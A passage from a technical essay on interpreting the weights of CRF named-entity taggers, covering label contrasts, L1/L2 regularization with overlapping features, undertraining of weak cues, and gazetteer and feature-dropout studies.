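|---|---|---|---|
| First token, without all capitals | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| First token, with all capitals | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Second token, without all capitals | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second token, with all capitals | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The same weights raise the probability of B-LOC from 0.09 to 0.30 at the first token and lower it from 0.25 to 0.05 at the second. B-LOC gains at the first token mostly because the probability of O falls sharply. At the second token, B-ORG already had a substantial probability, and it ends up with nearly all of it. In general, a label's marginal probability rises only if its exp(weight) exceeds the average exp(weight) over all labels, with each label counted in proportion to its marginal probability before the change.

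*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for a broader family of classifiers. An additive model computes each class's score by adding up a contribution from each feature, and a curve gives the size of each contribution. Logistic regression is the special case in which the curves are straight lines. People explain such a model by looking at the curves, and they assume that a class becomes more probable where its curve rises.

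The direction of a class's curve shows whether its probability rises or falls when there are two classes, but it can mislead with three or more, because adding the same curve to every class leaves the predictions unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, with three classes and a single feature, six sets of curves give identical predictions, including one set in which all three curves rise and one in which all three fall. In all six, the predicted probability of one class rises with the feature and the probabilities of the other two fall.

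Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms for choosing among the equivalent versions:

- **Monotonicity.** A class's curve should go up where the logarithm of its predicted probability goes up, and down where it goes down. The change in the logarithm is an average over the data points that have the feature value in question.
- **Smoothness.** Among the equivalent versions, the curves should have no unnecessary jumps. The paper measures this by adding up the squares of their slopes and jumps.

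Their correction, called Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), changes a trained model to satisfy the monotonicity axiom and makes the curves as smooth as the axiom allows. At each value of a feature, it adds the same number to every class's slope. This number is minus the average slope, unless that would give some class a slope of the wrong sign. In that case, API uses the nearest number that gives every slope the right sign.

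Such a number always exists because, when one feature changes, the classes whose scores rise most also have their probabilities grow by the largest factor. A single cutoff therefore separates the classes that gain probability from those that lose it, and the correction moves zero to that cutoff.

They tested API on records of nearly four million births in the United States in 2011, with 12 outcomes: survival, the ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. The usual way to plot such a model is to fix one class at zero, here survival, and show the others relative to it. In these plots, the curve for every cause of death fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found this misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

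After the correction, the causes did differ. The smallest babies had a much higher risk of dying from complications of preterm birth, but a lower risk of dying in an accident. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at a birth weight of about 1.5 kilograms. Medical experts confirmed these patterns.

The original plots were accurate as contrasts with survival, but people misread them as probabilities. A list of contrasts with O can mislead in the same way. The all-capitals feature favours B-LOC over O by 3.79, yet B-LOC lost most of its probability at the second token in the table.

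Much of this applies to the state features of a CRF, with the marginals at a token in place of the class probabilities. For an attribute that is either 0 or 1, the "curve" is a single step whose size is the weight. The smoothness axiom alone would then make the weights add up to zero over the labels, as L2 does. The monotonicity axiom might require a further shift, which a program could compute by switching the attribute on at many tokens and averaging the changes in the log marginals. But the resulting sign would still describe an average, and the attribute can have the opposite effect at individual tokens, as the two tokens above show.

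The correction removes the freedom to add a constant to one attribute's weights, but weight can still be moved between the transitions and the bias. In a CRF, an attribute at one token also changes the marginals of neighbouring tokens, and the axioms do not constrain those changes.

More recent additive models have the same difficulty. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) review models that use a small neural network to draw each feature's curve. A constant can move from one curve to another without changing the sum, much as weight can move from the bias to the transitions. A common solution is to require each curve to average zero. Zhang and colleagues argue for restraint in calling these models interpretable, partly because a rule that makes the curves unique may still give only one of several good explanations when features are correlated.

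### Pairs that have no weight

By default, CRFsuite gives unsupported features no weight, but two options change this. `feature.possible_states` creates a weight for every attribute with every label, and `feature.possible_transitions` creates one for every pair of labels. According to the CRFsuite manual, the first option can slow training drastically.

ELI5 trained its tagger with and without the option for transitions and kept the other settings the same:

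| Transition | Default | All transitions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| O to O | +3.281 | +2.732 |
| O to B-ORG | +3.468 | +1.360 |
| O to I-ORG | 0 | −6.190 |
| B-ORG to O | −0.096 | +0.419 |
| B-ORG to I-ORG | +4.739 | +5.392 |

In the default tagger, the forbidden transition from O to I-ORG has a weight of zero. This is a disadvantage, because the five transitions out of O that occur in training all have weights above 2. Compared with O to B-ORG, the zero weight divides the odds by about 32. In the second tagger, which allows all transitions, the weight is −6.19 and divides the odds by about 1,900. The second tagger does penalize the forbidden transition more, but the difference is smaller than it would be if zero were neutral.

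The weight for B-ORG followed by O is negative in the default table and positive in the other, so readers who saw only one table might reach opposite conclusions about whether organisation names tend to end after one token. Yet after B-ORG, the weight for I-ORG exceeds the weight for O by almost the same amount in both tables, 4.84 in one and 4.97 in the other.

The state weights changed too, so a fairer comparison includes them. For a title-case token after B-ORG, the transition, bias and title-case weights together give I-ORG a lead over O of 7.77 in the default tagger and 7.72 in the other. For a token that is not in title case, the lead is 1.24 in the default tagger and 0.14 in the other. The two taggers therefore largely agree about title-case words after the start of an organisation's name and differ more about other words, neither of which can be inferred from the change of sign.

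A weight in a printed table can also be zero because the L1 penalty removed it. This happened to the transition from B-LOC to B-LOC in ELI5's version with a c1 of 200. The pair does occur in the training data, and its weight in the default tagger is −0.098.

Missing weights sometimes make a single weight easier to interpret. Both Spanish taggers use the default for state features, so if a word occurs in training with only one label, its weights for the other eight labels stay at zero. Its one trained weight then equals the difference between that weight and each of the others. This probably applies to *efe-cantabria*, which has a weight of +11.01 for B-ORG.

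### Do locations often follow people's names?

A published reading of a Spanish tagger interprets a positive weight for I-PER followed by B-LOC as meaning that a location often comes right after a person's name. This can be tested with four taggers trained on the same Spanish sentences. If the sign reflected how often the pair occurs, it should be the same in all four.

| Tagger | I-PER to B-LOC | I-PER to O |
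|---|---|---|
| ELI5, default | −0.470 | −0.676 |
| ELI5, all transitions allowed | −0.242 | −0.766 |
| ELI5, c1 of 200 | 0 | −0.085 |
| sklearn-crfsuite, final tagger | +0.055 | below −0.17 |

The weight is negative in two taggers, zero in one and positive in the fourth. ELI5's taggers differ from sklearn-crfsuite's only in their settings and attributes, and locations follow people equally often in the text used for both. The positive weight, +0.055, multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

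The comparison with O is more stable, since the transition from I-PER to B-LOC has a higher weight than the transition from I-PER to O in all four taggers. But this does not show that locations are common after people's names either. In ELI5's default tagger, the transition weight is 0.21 higher for B-LOC, while the bias weight is 3.22 higher for O. A transition weight adjusts for what the state features do not predict, so a rare pair can have a positive weight if it is less rare than the other weights would imply.

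ELI5 similarly reads the weight of −1.758 for I-ORG followed by B-LOC as showing that locations rarely come right after an organisation's name. This reading has better support, because the weight is negative in all four taggers and is lower than the weight for I-ORG followed by O in three of them. Still, both readings are claims about how often two labels occur together in the training sentences, so anyone who has those sentences can check the claims by counting.

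## What happens to the weights when features overlap?

When several attributes hold at the same tokens, training divides one effect among them, so each printed weight reflects only part of it. Contrasts do not fix this, because the effect is split across attributes within a single label.

Features normally overlap in a tagger. In ELI5's Spanish tagger, a comma activates four attributes at once: the word, its last three characters, its part-of-speech tag and the first two letters of that tag.

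### Identical attributes

Suppose k attributes hold at exactly the same tokens, with weights w₁ to wₖ for some label. Wherever one of them adds to a score, the others do too, so only the total W = w₁ + … + wₖ affects the probabilities. The training data can determine W, but how W is split among the k weights depends on the penalty.

The sum of squares in the L2 penalty has two parts:

Σ wⱼ² = W²/k + Σ (wⱼ − W/k)²

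When k features always occur together, only the sum of their weights, W, affects the tagger's scores. L2 regularization penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which equals W²/k plus the sum of the squared differences between each weight and W/k. The first part is the same for every split of W. The second is zero only if every weight equals W/k, so L2 gives the features equal shares.

The sum of absolute values in the L1 penalty equals |W| as long as no two weights have opposite signs. For two attributes whose weights total 4, this sum is 4 for the splits (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0), but 6 for (5, −1). L1 alone therefore rules out opposite signs but doesn't determine how the total is split. Adding an L2 penalty, however weak, makes the shares equal again, because the L1 penalty is the same for every same-sign split.

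Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove these results for linear regression. The elastic net is the combination of L1 and L2 penalties. Their proof uses only the fact that the fit depends on the sum of the weights, so it also applies to a CRF. For linear regression with an L1 penalty, *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows how to compute the lowest and highest value each weight takes among the equally good solutions. In the example above, each weight can be anything from 0 to 4. The paper also finds that this ambiguity mainly concerns discrete predictors, and almost all of a tagger's attributes are discrete.

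With L1 alone, how identical attributes split the weight depends on the training algorithm. Some programs update one weight at a time, raising the first until the gap between its attribute's observed and expected counts shrinks to the strength of the penalty. The second attribute then has the same gap, which is too small to move its weight from zero, so the first keeps the whole total. ELI5 used L-BFGS, which updates all the weights together. Identical attributes that start at zero then get identical updates and stay equal, with or without L2. Equal weights in a printout therefore don't prove that training used L2.

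Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, write that under L2 each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the weight that one would get alone. This is only approximately right. The penalty on the total is proportional to W²/k, so it becomes lighter as copies are added and the total grows. Suppose the data favour a total of 6, the fit worsens with the square of the distance from 6, and the penalty holds a single attribute to 3:

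| Identical attributes | Total weight | Each weight | Each weight by the 1/k rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

Copying an attribute makes the tagger rely on it more, yet moves it down the list of top weights.

### A comma and a full stop

This happens in ELI5's first Spanish tagger. The table adds up the weights for O that come from a token's own word, ending and tag:

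| Token | Weights for O | Total |
|---|---|---|
| comma | 2.297, 2.297, 2.297, 2.297 | 9.188 |
| full stop | 4.416, 1.582, 1.582, 1.582 | 9.162 |
| opening bracket | 4.416, 1.150, 1.150, 1.150 | 7.866 |
| *y* ("and") | 2.124, 2.124, 1.859, 1.372 | 7.479 |
| hyphen | 1.610, 1.610, 1.610, 1.610 | 6.440 |

The comma's weights for O add up to only 0.026 more than the full stop's, but the full stop appears higher in the printed list. Its largest entry, 4.416, comes first, while the comma's four entries come fourth to seventh, after the start of a sentence and the bias. Comparing only the largest entries would suggest that a full stop raises the odds of O about eight times as much as a comma does, since the comma's largest is 2.297 and exp(4.416 − 2.297) ≈ 8.3.

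The 4.416 belongs to the attribute "tag begins with Fp". This attribute also holds at brackets, whose tags are Fpa and Fpt, so it does not duplicate the full stop's other three attributes. Its weight is larger because the L2 formula makes each weight proportional to the gap between the observed and expected counts. The gap for "tag begins with Fp" is the sum of the gaps at full stops, opening brackets and closing brackets. In a fully trained tagger with only an L2 penalty, its weight would therefore equal the sum of the weights of the three exact tags. ELI5 also used L1 and stopped after 20 rounds, so the sum is not exact here, but a broad attribute still tends to get more weight than the narrower ones it covers.

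A full stop usually ends a sentence, so the end-of-sentence attribute (+1.984 for O) overlaps with all four of the full stop's attributes. Including it would raise the total for a final full stop to 11.146. It should be included only if the question is about full stops at the end of a sentence rather than full stops in general.

### Nearly identical attributes

Most overlapping attributes differ at a few tokens. For these, Zou and Hastie prove a bound on the difference between two weights. It applies to linear regression with predictors on a common scale and to weights of the same sign:

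|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ (|y| / λ₂) × √(2(1 − ρ))

Here βᵢ and βⱼ are the two weights, |y| is the length of the vector of outcomes, λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty and ρ is the correlation between the two predictors. As ρ approaches 1, the weights must become equal. The proof works by comparing the conditions that the two weights satisfy at the best fit. The L1 terms are the same in both conditions and cancel, so the difference between the weights is proportional to (xᵢ − xⱼ) · r / λ₂, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the predictors and r is the vector of prediction errors. This difference is small when the predictors are nearly the same.

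In the slides of a talk with the same title, Zou and Hastie extend the bound to two-class classifiers. The corresponding bound for a CRF is easy to derive. The gaps of two attributes can differ only because of tokens where one attribute holds and the other does not, and each such token changes the difference by at most 1. For any one label, then:

|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ σ² × (number of training tokens where exactly one of the two attributes holds)

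This bound is weak at common settings. If the penalty is c2 times the square of each weight, a c2 of 0.1 corresponds to a σ² of 5. When two attributes differ on a single token, the bound then allows their weights to differ by up to 5, which is larger than almost every weight in ELI5's lists. Exact copies must still get equal weights, but in a lightly regularised tagger the bound barely limits how far the weights of near-copies can differ.

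Near-copies often get similar weights. For B-LOC, "word is madrid" has +0.905 and "ends in rid" has +0.906. But a small difference between near-copies can matter, as it does for *y*. The word attribute ignores capitals, so it applies to both *y* and *Y*, while the ending attribute distinguishes them. Python treats a single capital letter as both title case and all capitals, and the two shape attributes together give *Y* −9.889 for O. The word attribute helps offset this penalty when *Y* opens a sentence, which probably explains why its weight is 1.859 and the ending attribute's is only 1.372.

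Under L1, by contrast, training may keep only one of two near-copies. Suppose attribute A fits the data slightly better than attribute B. Moving weight from B to A improves the fit without changing the L1 penalty, so training may move all of it. B then has a weight of zero, although it would have worked almost as well. If a few training sentences were different, training might keep B instead.

Zou and Hastie illustrate this with six predictors. Three are noisy copies of one hidden quantity, one with its sign reversed, and the other three are noisy copies of a second. The outcome depends mainly on the first quantity. Under L1 alone, the weights changed erratically as the penalty varied and did not reveal the two groups. With some L2 added, the weights changed smoothly, and the three copies of the first quantity stood out as a group.

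In a larger simulation, 15 predictors in three groups of five all had the same true weight, and 25 others were noise. The median elastic net model had 16 nonzero weights, while the median L1 model had 11 and so left out at least four of the 15 real predictors.

### Training again with a stronger penalty

Raising c1 from 0.1 to 200, which ELI5 did in the hope of keeping only general features, cut the number of state features for O from 20,245 to 59, and the number for all nine labels from 48,998 to 165. These are some of the changes:

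| State feature | Weight with c1 = 0.1 | Weight with c1 = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| O, title case | −6.166 | −5.446 |
| O, all capitals | −3.723 | −3.552 |
| O, tag begins with Fp | +4.416 | +2.478 |
| O, each of the four comma attributes | +2.297 | +0.400 |
| B-LOC, previous word is *en* ("in") | +2.224 | +1.417 |
| B-LOC, word is *madrid* | +0.905 | 0 |
| B-ORG, all capitals | +2.519 | +1.681 |
| B-ORG, word is *efe* | +2.695 | +0.282 |
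| B-ORG, ends in *EFE* | +2.084 | +0.234 |

The word shapes keep most of their weight for O, but all the place names have disappeared from the list for B-LOC. The duplicates remain even though c1 is now 2,000 times c2, and the comma still has four equal entries. Those four weights now total only 1.600, less than the full stop gets from its tag group alone, so the two punctuation marks are no longer nearly tied. Under a heavy L1 penalty, one attribute shared by full stops and both kinds of bracket incurs a smaller penalty than separate attributes for each.

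The news agency EFE gives reason to doubt that the sparse tagger's short list explains the first tagger. In the first tagger, the attributes for EFE's name, ending and capitals contribute 7.298 to B-ORG, and 65% of that comes from the name and the ending. In the sparse tagger, they contribute 2.197, and only 23% comes from the name and the ending. Someone who read only the sparse list would reasonably conclude that the first tagger also recognises EFE mostly by its capitals, which is false.

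The sparse list for B-ORG also contains several attributes for brackets around the token, which together add about 0.90. The first sentence of the training data contains "(EFE)", so these attributes may partly replace the memorised name. No bracket attribute appears among the 30 weights that ELI5 prints for B-ORG in the first tagger.

The stronger penalty also selects for frequency, and only indirectly for generality. With c1 at 200, an attribute can get a positive weight for a label only if its observed count with that label exceeds the expected count by at least 200, so it has to occur with the label at least 200 times in the training text. A suffix shared by 150 different place names would disappear, as would a name that occurs once. *Efe* keeps a small weight because the agency's name is so frequent.

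Some evidence supports using a sparse model to read a dense one. In an experiment on turning English spelling into sounds, Sokolovska and colleagues found that the features that kept nonzero weights under L1 were largely those that already had large weights under L2. Raising L1 from zero to 0.5 reduced the number of features that combine a letter with two successive sounds from 73,034 to 3,077, while the error rate on test words rose only from 14.0% to 14.3%. But the attributes never overlapped, because the model tested one letter at a time and a letter cannot be both *a* and *b*. The experiment therefore did not test how L1 distributes weight among near-copies.

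The sparse tagger is best understood as another model trained on the same data. It shows which attributes suffice when training heavily penalizes every unit of weight. ELI5 suggests that the change probably made the labels worse but does not measure the effect, so it is unclear how often its two taggers agree.

### Rankings that change

*Classification with correlated features* (Toloşi and Lengauer, 2011) reports simulations in which the weights or importance scores of correlated features fell as their group grew. This happened with several kinds of model, including logistic regression with an L1 penalty and random forests. Useful features in a large group could therefore rank below a less useful feature that had no near-copies. Clustering similar features before training reduced this bias and made the models more stable.

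In a tagger, the number of features in an overlapping group often depends on how the developer wrote the code. For commas, hyphens and proper nouns, ELI5's two tag attributes are identical, so removing one would raise the printed weight of the other even though the language and data had not changed.

Rankings can also change when the training data change slightly. Okyere and Nyanney (2026), in *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models for breast cancer risk*, trained models to classify tumours from 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They trained one model on each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the training data, and called a measurement stable if it had a nonzero weight in at least 70% of the models.

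| Penalty | Stable measurements | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 9 of 30 | 99.1% |
| L1 and L2 | 22 of 30 | 99.1% |
| L2 | 30 of 30 | 99.1% |

The stable set under L1 includes the largest radius among the nuclei but neither the largest perimeter nor the largest area. The stable set under both penalties includes all three. A nucleus with a large radius also has a large perimeter and area, so the absence of perimeter and area from the L1 set is no evidence that they are unrelated to cancer. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the lists either, since each model made one mistake on 115 test cases.

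L2 almost never sets a weight to exactly zero, so every measurement passes by default. Its perfect result therefore does not show whether the order of the weights was stable. The study also used one small medical dataset with strong correlations, and a tagger with tens of thousands of sparse attributes could behave differently.

Changing one setting can reorder a list of the largest weights, even when the training data stays the same. When ELI5 allowed weights for label pairs that never occur in training, the start-of-sentence weight for O rose from 3.116 to 4.931 and moved into first place, ahead of "tag begins with Fp", which fell from 4.416 to 3.754. The comma's total barely changed, from 9.188 to 9.312.

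### Remedies and their limits

When attributes are exact copies of each other, the sum of their weights is the right number to report, because every equivalent way of splitting the weight among them has the same sum. To find the copies, a developer can check which attributes hold at the same training tokens. Equal weights suggest that attributes are copies but don't prove it. In ELI5's sparse tagger, the common-noun tag and the word *de* ("of") both have a weight of −0.547 for O, but *de* is a preposition, so the two aren't copies.

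When features overlap only partly, the group has no single sum. "Tag begins with Fp" contributes to the totals for full stops and for both kinds of bracket, so it is clearer to choose a kind of token and add up the weights of all the features that hold for it, as the punctuation table does. Like single weights, these sums are meaningful only when compared between labels. They also depend on the code, since extra copies of a feature increase the total.

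*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) recommends commonality analysis for correlated features in linear regression. This method divides the variation a model explains into parts unique to one feature and parts shared by several. It avoids crediting a shared effect to one feature, but k features produce 2ᵏ − 1 parts, so it is practical only for small groups. A CRF would also need a different measure of fit, because its output is a sequence of labels rather than a number.

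To compute bootstrap intervals, a developer can draw random samples of the training sentences, train a tagger on each sample and report the range of every weight. The samples should consist of whole sentences, since the labels within a sentence depend on one another. sklearn-crfsuite's first Spanish tagger took 32 seconds to train, so 1,000 repetitions at that speed would take about nine hours.

The intervals can hide the problem they are meant to expose. Exact copies of a feature stay identical in every sample, so with L2 their small shares of the weight can have narrow intervals, and a reader might mistake a strong cue for a reliably weak one. With L1, two near-copies might each be selected in half of the samples, so both would fail a 70% threshold even if every sample included one of them. Reporting intervals for the group totals and counting how often at least one member of the group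 has a nonzero weight avoids both mistakes. All these intervals describe weights that the penalty has pulled towards zero, so they are not ranges for the weights an unpenalised tagger would learn.

If a group total stays large when the tagger is trained with a wide range of penalties c1 and c2, the conclusion does not depend on one arbitrary setting. The title-case weight for O stays large in both of ELI5's versions, but its contrast with B-LOC falls from 8.70 to 6.63, a larger drop than you would expect from the weight for O alone. Each version also needs a score on held-out text, because a feature that keeps a large weight only in a poor tagger reveals little about a good one. A cue may lose its weight because it is rare, and a cue that overlaps with a stronger one can lose weight while remaining useful on its own.

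## Can a useful cue end up with a small weight?

A cue that would have a large weight by itself can end up with a weight near zero if a stronger cue covers the same tokens in training. Researchers call this undertraining. Nearly all of the weight can go to the stronger cue, whereas identical attributes split it equally.

### Why the weaker cue stops growing

Training adjusts a weight according to the gap between its feature's observed and expected counts. The expected count depends on the probability the model gives the label, no matter which features produce that probability. A strong feature therefore closes the gap for every weaker feature that occurs at the same tokens.

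Suppose a tagger has to find the recipient's name in spoken commands such as "tell Ana that I'm late". In the training data, the word after *tell* is a name all 100 times. With two labels and all weights at zero, the tagger gives each of these words a 0.5 probability of being a name, so the expected count is 50 and the gap between the actual and expected counts is 50. If a dictionary feature has already raised the probability to 0.99, the gap is only 1, and the weight for "previous word is tell" grows one fiftieth as fast.

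The table shows the trained weights in three versions of this example. Each attribute has one weight, which adds to the log odds of "name", and both attributes hold only at words that are names. The L2 penalty has a σ² of 10, which Sutton and McCallum call typical for medium-sized training sets.

| Attributes in training | Weight of "previous word is tell" | Weight of "in the dictionary" | Probability of "name" for an unlisted word after *tell* |
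|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word only | 5.24 | none | 0.995 |
| Both, dictionary matches the same 100 tokens | 2.92 | 2.92 | 0.949 |
| Both, dictionary matches those 100 and 900 other names | 0.47 | 7.20 | 0.615 |

The cue is equally reliable in all three versions, but in the last one it has less than a tenth of the weight it gets alone. The dictionary attribute needs a large weight anyway for the other 900 names, and with that weight in place, adding the previous word hardly improves the predictions.

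Longer training would not raise the weaker cue's weight. Sutton and McCallum point out that a CRF's training objective has exactly one optimum once it includes an L2 penalty. The weights in the table are at that optimum, so the word "undertraining" is slightly misleading. In a structured perceptron, which changes its weights only after a mistake, the weaker cue's weight stops changing once the stronger cue is enough for the model to tag the training sentences correctly.

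*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a general version of this for a two-class neural network that is trained with an L2 penalty and is so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. If two features overlap, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. A "feature" in this proof is a direction in the data, not a named attribute, so the theorem does not predict the weight of any particular cue in a tagger.

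### Ten weak variables and one strong one

In a well-known case from the 1990s, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a self-driving vehicle along a dirt road with a ditch on the right. On the way back the ditch was on the left, and the vehicle swerved from one side of the road to the other. The network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, although it could also weakly detect the edges of the road.

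Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, retell this story and reproduce the effect with logistic regression on artificial data. They drew ten independent random variables and made the probability of the positive class depend on their sum, so each variable contributed a little. They added an eleventh variable equal to α times the same sum plus a little noise, where α set its strength.

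For several values of α, they trained a classifier on 1,000 cases with all 11 variables and tested it with and without the strong one. They repeated this on 100 random datasets. When α was small, removing the strong variable made no difference. When α was large, accuracy dropped sharply, even though the ten weak variables still contained the same information.

The L2 penalty explains much of this result. At α = 10, a weight of 0.1 on the strong variable has almost the same effect as a weight of 1 on each of the ten weak ones. The squared weights add up to 0.01 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the penalty strongly favours the first.

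The accuracy probably fell because a sample of 1,000 cases leaves random errors in the ten weights, and these errors were larger than the small weight the variables still had in common. Small weights alone would not ruin the predictions, because ten tiny but equal weights would still give the right class. If random errors were the cause, even the order of the weak cues in a printed list would be mostly due to chance.

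### Training the cues apart

Sutton and colleagues then tried a remedy on real text. They divided the features of a CRF into two overlapping groups, trained a separate CRF on each group and combined the two models. For named-entity recognition, one group had character sequences and the other had lists of people, places and companies. For noun-phrase chunking, which marks the noun phrases in a sentence, one group had part-of-speech tags and the other had word lists. Both groups also included basic features such as the word itself.

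| Task | One CRF, basic features | One CRF, all features | Two CRFs, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (F1) | 81.52 | 85.45 | 86.61 |
| Noun phrases (F1) | 89.60 | 94.34 | 94.77 |

In the chunking task, the word lists did not help the single CRF. They improved the result only when Sutton and colleagues trained them separately from the tags.

The method of combination matters for anyone who reads weights. It multiplies the two probabilities of each label sequence, after raising each to a power α₁ or α₂, where the two powers add up to 1. Since the logarithm of a CRF's probability is a sum of weights minus log Z(x), the result is again a single CRF, and each of its weights is an average:

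combined weight = α₁ × (weight in the first CRF) + α₂ × (weight in the second CRF)

A feature missing from one of the CRFs has a weight of zero there. The combined tagger has the same features as the tagger trained on everything at once, so ordinary training could have produced the same weights. It returned different weights because they did better on the training objective, but the combined tagger's weights worked better on new text.

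Sutton and colleagues argue that reducing overfitting in the usual sense did not cause the gain, because all their models, including the combined one, scored an F1 of 99.9 on the training text. They accept that undertraining can count as a special type of overfitting, in which some features are more informative in the training text than in the test text.

### Name lists that spoil correct labels

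In the same month, Smith and Osborne (2006), in *Using Gazetteers in Discriminative Information Extraction*, independently described the problem by looking at individual errors. Their first CRF had 450,345 features for words, part-of-speech tags and word shapes. Their second added 8,329 features from seven gazetteers (lists of known names), which included 88,799 surnames and 27,635 place names.

The gazetteers raised F1 on the English test text of CoNLL-2003 from 83.97 to 84.70. This modest gain conceals changes in both directions:

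| | Correct with gazetteers | Wrong with gazetteers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without gazetteers | 44,945 tokens | 160 tokens |
| Wrong without gazetteers | 228 tokens | 1,333 tokens |

For every ten tokens that the gazetteers corrected, they spoiled seven.

Some of the spoiled tokens were in a gazetteer. In *about Healy*, the tagger labeled *Healy* I-LOC, but the correct label is I-PER (this dataset uses I labels even for the first token of most names). *Healy* is in both the surname list and the place list. The place list had a weight of 4.20 for I-LOC, while the surname list had 1.96 for I-PER and the word *Healy* had only 0.25 for I-PER.

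These three weights favour I-LOC by 1.99, which multiplies its odds by about 7. A full comparison would also need each attribute's weight for the other label, which Smith and Osborne do not report. They do report that *Healy* occurred in the training text as I-PER and that the CRF without gazetteers labelled it correctly. A reader who saw the weight of 0.25 might think the word was poor evidence for a person, even though it appeared as one in the training text.

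The other errors are stronger evidence of undertraining. In a sentence containing *Chanderpaul was*, the first CRF correctly labelled *Chanderpaul* as a person, and the second labelled it O. No word in the sentence was in any gazetteer, so the same features were active in both CRFs. The error must therefore come from a change in the weights of the ordinary features.

Smith and Osborne first tried to fix this by penalising the gazetteer features more and the other features less. The best single setting, a variance (σ²) of 45 for all features, gave an F1 of 90.40 on the development text. Six settings with separate variances gave F1 scores between 90.30 and 90.41, so Smith and Osborne concluded that the size of the penalty was not the problem.

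This evidence is weaker than it seems because the variances they list stay between 40 and 50, and Sutton and McCallum note that accuracy often barely changes when the variance varies by up to a factor of ten. A much wider gap between the two penalties might have had more effect.

Training the gazetteer features separately worked better. Smith and Osborne put them in a small CRF with a few basic word and transition features, and combined it with the first CRF by the same multiplication of probabilities. Test F1 rose from 84.70 to 85.98. The gain depended on training the gazetteer features apart from most others. When the small CRF also included sequences of words and tags, F1 was 84.59, slightly worse than with ordinary training. In a version that scored 85.59, spoiled tokens fell from 160 to 114 and corrected tokens rose from 228 to 305.

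Memorised words, like name lists, can keep the weights of other features small. Smith and Osborne picked out features that occur exactly once in the training text and whose attribute never occurs with another label. Training these separately from the rest gave an F1 of 85.79, almost as high as training the gazetteer features separately. The large weights for exact names in the Spanish taggers may likewise have kept the weights for context words small.

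### When the strong cue is missing

Xu and Sarikaya (2014), in *Targeted Feature Dropout for Robust Slot Filling in Natural Language Understanding*, varied the strength of the competing cue directly. Their CRF had to find place names in spoken questions about the weather, and they trained it on about 20,000 questions. They simulated dictionaries that covered between none and all of the places in the data, and then tested the tagger on places that had not occurred in training:

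| Dictionary coverage | F1, new places in the dictionary | F1, new places not in the dictionary | The same, with feature dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| 25% | 97.3 | 92.9 | 95.9 |
| 50% | 97.7 | 89.4 | 95.0 |
| 75% | 98.4 | 82.6 | 94.9 |
| 100% | 99.5 | 1.3 | 94.9 |

The tagger has to rely on the surrounding words to recognize a new place outside the dictionary. The first row shows that these words were enough for an F1 of 94.4, but they became almost useless with full coverage. The collapse comes at the end because, at 75% coverage, the tagger still had to learn to recognize a quarter of the places in the data from context. At 100%, the dictionary identified every place. Xu and Sarikaya used perceptron training, which changes weights only when the tagger makes a mistake, so there were then few mistakes left to adjust the context weights.

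The ordinary test gave no warning. As coverage rose from 0% to 100%, F1 on the original test questions rose from 96.7 to 98.8.

Even without a dictionary, frequent words can cause the problem. In a set of flight enquiries, almost every city name occurred more than five times in training. When Xu and Sarikaya replaced the city names in the test questions with an unknown word, F1 for destination cities fell from 97.0 to 80.7.

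Their remedy, feature dropout, gives the features that depend on the name itself a 0.25 probability of being switched off at each training example, so the tagger has to label some names from context alone. With full dictionary coverage, this raised F1 on unlisted places from 1.3 to 94.9 but lowered it on the original test from 98.8 to 97.2. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many new names appear in the text it will tag. *Gradient Starvation* likewise notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is just as reliable in new data.

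### How to treat a small weight

A small weight is no evidence that a cue is uninformative. The largest weights can show what a tagger relies on, but not every cue it could have used. In the *tell* example, the word after *tell* was always a name, but the weight was only 0.47, so someone studying how people phrase commands would learn little from it.

To check a suspiciously small weight, a developer can remove the strong overlapping features, retrain and see whether the weight grows. The developer can also test the tagger only where the strong cue is absent, as Xu and Sarikaya did. The bracket attributes in ELI5's sparse list for B-ORG may be an example of such growth, but the heavier penalty changed many other weights, so retraining without the word *efe* would be a cleaner test.

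### The same effect in neural networks

Neural taggers can also have this problem. *GEMNET* (Meng, Fang and colleagues, 2021) attributes some of their disappointing results with gazetteers to undertraining, because a model can learn to rely mostly on either the gazetteer or the context. The GEMNET tagger instead calculates how much to rely on each source for each word. Its gazetteer part is trained first, while the pretrained language model stays fixed, so that it has to learn something useful before the two are trained together.

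Recent work on models that combine sound and images describes the same mechanism. According to *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025), the stronger input brings the predicted probability so close to the correct answer that almost no error is left for the weaker input to learn from. In the *AIM* (2025) experiments, the sound part of a network did about as well after joint training as after training alone, but the image part did much worse.

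Shin, Kim and Kim (2026, *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*) found a related problem in language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. After they trained one model further on questions it could not reliably answer without the video, its accuracy on similar questions rose from 49.1% to 89.6%. On a different test, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, but accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%, so the model now relied more on patterns in the wording.

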